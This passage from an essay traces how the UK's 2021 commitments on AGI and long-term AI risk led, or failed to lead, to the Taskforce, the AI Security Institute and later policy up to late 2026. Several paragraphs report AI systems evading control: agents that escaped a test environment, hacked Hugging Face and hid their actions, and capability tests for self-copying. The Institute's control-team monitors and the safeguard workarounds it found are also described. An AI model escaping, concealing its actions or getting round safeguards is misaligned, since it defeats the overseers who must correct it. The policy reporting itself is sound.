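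The office was small and busy. In the ten months before the Action Plan, it announced scholarships, commissioned research on how businesses adopt and sell AI, helped to set up the Standards Hub and wrote the regulatory outline, while serving as the AI Council's secretariat. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* later recommended "sharpening" the office, among other changes to how government handled AI. Too few staff is a plausible reason for doing less on long-term risk, but it does not explain why the office left that work in particular undone when it finished so much else. That may be because busy offices tend to do first what their ministers have promised to publish.

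Political turnover explains only part of the delay. The command paper's deadline for horizon scanning passed in March 2022, when the government that had set it was still in place, and the ministers who had signed the strategy also signed the Action Plan. The changes of that summer and autumn may well have prevented officials from catching up before the later deadline, but the Resilience Framework still came out under the year's third prime minister. Mordaunt's move in 2021 may have mattered more than the changes of prime minister, because it removed the only minister known to have raised the subject in public.

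There was little public pressure before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Few voters had used a language model, and no minister risked embarrassment over the lack of a horizon scanning team. However, a House of Commons committee was already holding an inquiry into how to govern AI. The ICO's *UK Parliament consultation* (2022) gives the closing date for evidence as 25 November, five days before the release.

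Political attention to AI safety grew quickly. In August 2023, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues wrote in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* that the prime minister and other senior members of the government were "now routinely mentioning AI safety". They still judged Britain "inadequately resilient" to AI's risks, and pointed out that experts had warned of losing control of AI as early as 1972.

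The timing supports this explanation, but it cannot separate public pressure from new evidence, because the models that caught the public's attention also showed officials how fast the technology was advancing. The defence strategy is a partial exception, since it mentioned existential risk five months before ChatGPT, when researchers were commenting on its drafts but few other people were paying attention. In 2022, a few well-placed people could get a sentence into a government document, but they had not yet persuaded ministers to set up an organisation to act on it.

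## Whether the institutions created from 2023 carried out the 2021 commitments

Ministers addressed AGI again on 29 March 2023, in the white paper that the strategy had promised. In it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed a central team to monitor AI risks that no single regulator covers, including "high impact but low probability" risks such as biological dangers and "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence".

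This went further than the 2021 statement because it used the word "existential" and assigned the risk to a team whose existence outsiders could later check. But the department called the risk improbable, which ministers had not done in 2021, and gave no estimate. Elsewhere in the white paper, it warned that giving too much responsibility to the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, would hamper innovation. Seven months later, the government launched an institute to test those models for dangers.

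### How policy changed in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than the one first used in ChatGPT, two weeks before the white paper came out, which was probably too late for officials to rewrite the paper. In April ministers announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. Its original purpose was at least partly economic, since Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* describes the money as funding to develop foundation models.

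On 24 May Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and the Taskforce would also work on AI safety. On 26 October, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK government, 2023), Sunak announced that he was publishing the government's analysis of AI's risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He counted people losing control of AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

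A week later he hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where he launched the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Taskforce. The countries attending signed a declaration that warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. This wording was close to Britain's in 2021, and the signatories included the United States and China.

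Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, accepted before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee on 28 November that the emphasis had moved to safety after the white paper (*Large language models*, 2023). He said the white paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation "at the expense of safety", but insisted that its content had not. SCL reports that the committee later found that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and needed to pay more attention to opportunities and near-term risks.

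### Whether the May statement was a first

Silicon UK treated the 24 May statement as the first official acknowledgement of existential risk from AI. LBC also referred to the risk in its headline, *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears* (2023).

The statement may have been a first for Downing Street, but other parts of the government had already used the word "existential". The Ministry of Defence used it about AI in June 2022, and the white paper used it about AGI eight weeks before the statement. The 2021 strategy discussed "extreme risks that could be made real with AGI" without using the word. Ritchie and colleagues quote Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asking the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He was being flippant, and no policy followed.

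The May statement was also weaker than the coverage implied. It listed existential threats among the topics discussed at a meeting, whereas in 2021 ministers had stated the government's own view. Some journalists treated the May statement as a new departure, which suggests that the 2021 passage had received little notice.

### What carried out each pledge

Most of the 2021 pledges on long-term risk now have some later counterpart.

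| Pledge in 2021 | Nearest match | Start | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate government's technical expertise | Foundation Model Taskforce, then the AI Safety Institute | April and November 2023 | £100 million, then about £65 million a year |
| Evaluate the value of research infrastructure | Public supercomputers for AI research | Announced by March 2023 | £900 million, then a further £500 million |
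| Monitor AI's progress | The Institute's tests and its trends report | 2023; report in December 2025 | Part of the Institute's budget |
| Set up horizon scanning | Central AI Risk Function | Autumn 2023 | No figure found |
| Assess long-term risks across government | A paper on future risks, and the Central AI Risk Function | October 2023 | No figure found |
| Work with security, defence and researchers on catastrophic risks | The Institute's partnerships and its research on control | From 2023 | Part of the Institute's budget |
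| Treat AI as a top-level security issue | A Cabinet committee on AI | November 2026 | None needed |
| Support safety through research on AI theory | The Institute's Alignment Project | July 2025 | About £15 million at launch |

The government did more on technical expertise than it had promised. It had pledged only to evaluate what officials knew, and by 2023 ministers had concluded that officials knew too little. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that governments can make effective policy only if they "understand the technology better than they do today". It adds that companies' safety research has no common standard, and that only governments have the secret knowledge needed for some national security tests.

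Camrose put the Institute's budget at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total, as long as it kept proving its worth. Most of this would pay for people, and the rest for computing power and secure premises. No reliable figure for the number of staff has been found.

Ministers followed the strategy less closely on research infrastructure. The strategy had raised the question of what such infrastructure could contribute to understanding long-term risk, but ministers bought the supercomputers without publishing an answer. A new government shelved the largest, planned for Edinburgh, in August 2024 and revived it in June 2025. The Institute can use public supercomputers for safety research, but ministers mostly justify them by their economic benefits. In a Commons debate in December 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), the minister mentioned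 researchers' access to computing power when answering a question about growth.

Monitoring has improved a great deal, and a minister can now get a useful answer on whether the 2021 risk is growing. In 2022 the government was counting AI companies and their customers. The Institute now tests what the models can do, for example by giving a model the separate steps it would need to copy itself to another computer and recording how many it completes. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a written answer by Narayan. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving", as the House of Lords Library notes.

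Horizon scanning began about a year after the later of its two deadlines. DSIT staffed the team responsible, the Central AI Risk Function, with regulatory specialists, lawyers, economists and AI forecasters. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official in charge of AI regulation, told the Lords committee that she did not know the team's budget. Camrose described its scanning as "focused on where we are with today's technology", although the team was supposed to watch for AGI. Greenhalgh described a wider remit covering all AI risks, and the House of Lords Library reports that the team now works with the Institute on loss of control.

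The team was also supposed to produce a public register of AI risks within about a year of the white paper. In February 2024, about a month before it was due, ministers were still planning to consult on its contents.

*Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which the Government Office for Science wrote for the summit, is the nearest thing to the promised assessment of long-term risk. It concentrates on risks that might emerge as the most capable systems develop, and leaves out present harms, which other publications covered. The Office for AI should have coordinated this kind of work from 2021, though the paper's conclusions were necessarily tentative. According to the House of Lords Library, it was not known how quickly AI might become able to undermine human control, or whether it would do so.

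### Catastrophic risk

The Institute brings together national security, defence and leading researchers, the three groups that were meant to work on catastrophic risk under the strategy. It works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the Institute's interim director.

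Two of the Institute's teams deal directly with the danger that ministers called "non-aligned". The House of Lords Library describes their work:

- The alignment team funds research on training AI systems to do what people intend. It looks for methods that need little human supervision, because people may not be able to check the work of very capable systems.
- The control team assumes that training may have failed. It designs and tests safeguards, such as a second AI system that flags suspicious behaviour for a person to examine.

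The government also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to respond to a loss of control over AI. In its July 2025 report, RAND recommended an agreed definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, and plans for escalation and containment. It also asked governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents. Britain still has no general reporting requirement.

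*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes how agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment that summer, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. Ministers responded with plans for a team to deal with such incidents.

The Institute can study possible catastrophes and advise companies on how to avoid them, but it cannot order companies to do anything. Its work therefore fits well with the promise to "understand" how to prevent catastrophe, but does not fulfil the promise to "actively direct" the technology.

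### Whether the strategy caused any of this

A counterpart is not necessarily a consequence. Officials might have founded the same bodies in 2023 if nobody had mentioned AGI in 2021.

The best evidence of a connection is the AI Council's advisory role. DSIT wrote in the white paper that the Council had advised on developing the National AI Strategy. Some of its members, including Tabitha Goldstaub and Wendy Hall, later wrote a briefing on foundation models that cites the strategy. In it the AI Council called for "further progress delivering foundational AI policy frameworks". Greenhalgh then told the Lords committee that advice from the Council and other experts had helped drive the Taskforce's creation.

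This chain is plausible but has two weaknesses. Greenhalgh spoke after the committee's chair asked whether ministers had unfairly blamed the Council for failing to warn them about large language models, so she had reason to be generous. The briefing was about Britain's "foundation model opportunity", which connects the Taskforce more clearly to the strategy's economic ambitions than to its statement on AGI. The Council's own roadmap had not mentioned AGI.

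The people involved are another possible link. Leung had earlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the strategy had cited its founder, Allan Dafoe. James Phillips, a former science adviser in Johnson's Downing Street, co-wrote a June 2023 report by the Tony Blair Institute. These careers show that some of the same people stayed interested in the subject, but not that the 2021 text made a difference. The strategy does not name its drafters, so outsiders cannot trace where they went next.

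The rival explanation is that new models, a new prime minister and his advisers changed the policy. Ritchie and colleagues note that the strategy proposed future work on catastrophic risks, but credit ChatGPT with "galvanising concerns" that the existing approach might be insufficient. Burnham credited Sunak for the Institute, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

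Outside advice probably affected the new body's form. According to the Tony Blair Institute's summary, the Blair report, which William Hague co-signed, called for a national laboratory to work with companies and other countries on safe AI. The AI Safety Institute that Sunak launched five months later resembles this proposal, though the Taskforce already existed.

The timing strongly favours this second explanation. Ministers did little about AGI in the fourteen months between the strategy and ChatGPT, then set up the Taskforce within five months of ChatGPT's release. The white paper is even stronger evidence. It was the strategy's direct product, so if the 2021 statement had been driving policy, the change should have appeared there. Instead, the white paper mentioned AGI only in part of a sentence in a box, and the real change came later, from Downing Street.

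The United States announced its own AI safety institute in the week of the Bletchley summit, even though the White House had played down superintelligence in 2016 and had made no statement like the British one. A government evidently did not need to have made such a statement in 2021 to act in 2023, but the Americans may have acted partly because the British were hosting a summit.

The strategy may still have helped officials justify proposing such work, but on the available evidence it was at most a minor cause.

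### The Institute's new name and legal footing

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government told Parliament the same day that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech, bias or discrimination (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

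All the dangers in Kyle's list come from people misusing AI rather than from a system pursuing its own goals. Research on the risk described in 2021 continued, though someone reading only the announcement could have concluded that the government had dropped the subject. The Institute set out its work on control and alignment the month after the announcement. In October, Lloyd's ministerial answer, *AI Security Institute* (2025), included "risks from autonomous systems" in the Institute's remit.

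Ministers said in January 2025 that they intended to make the Institute a statutory body, but they have not legislated. Its website still lists it as part of DSIT, which has been abolished. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute praised the body's technical ability but found it disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

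The Institute has only voluntary access to models, and its record is mixed. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that MPs found in 2024 that some developers had not let the Institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to at Bletchley. In 2026 the Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch. In a Lords exchange that June, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a peer complained that the Institute had found ways round their safeguards and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway.

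In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports the government's reply that the Institute and Anthropic were still working closely together, and that the Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release. Both reports can be true. The monitoring that ministers promised in 2021 now exists, but a company can interrupt it by refusing to take part.

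Funding is less of a problem. The November 2026 Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does not give the Institute's share.

### From "non-aligned AGI" to "loss of control"

Ministers and officials now mostly refer to "loss of control" rather than non-aligned AGI, the term used in the strategy. The newer term is more useful because people disagree about what counts as AGI and could argue indefinitely about whether the risk had arrived. Loss of control is an event, and it can happen with a system well short of AGI, as it did with the escaped agents of 2026.

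The security services have adopted this language too. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, spoke publicly of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not predicting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm.

Ministers were more guarded at first. In December 2025 Narayan wrote that the possibility of losing control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". This was weaker than the 2021 statement, in which the government itself took the risk seriously. Another minister came closer to the 2021 wording when a peer quoted the Institute's warning of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the minister replied that the government takes the Institute's advice "very seriously".

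In September 2026 the government declined to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government did not think a ban was the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

The language became much more urgent that November. The Institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*; Henry de Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in 2023. According to the passages Burnham read to MPs, companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development. The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s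 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

Burnham published the letter on 30 November and said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Ministers had described the danger as long-term in 2021 and improbable in 2023. Burnham described it as near, on the advice of a body created after the strategy was written. He asked that body to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.
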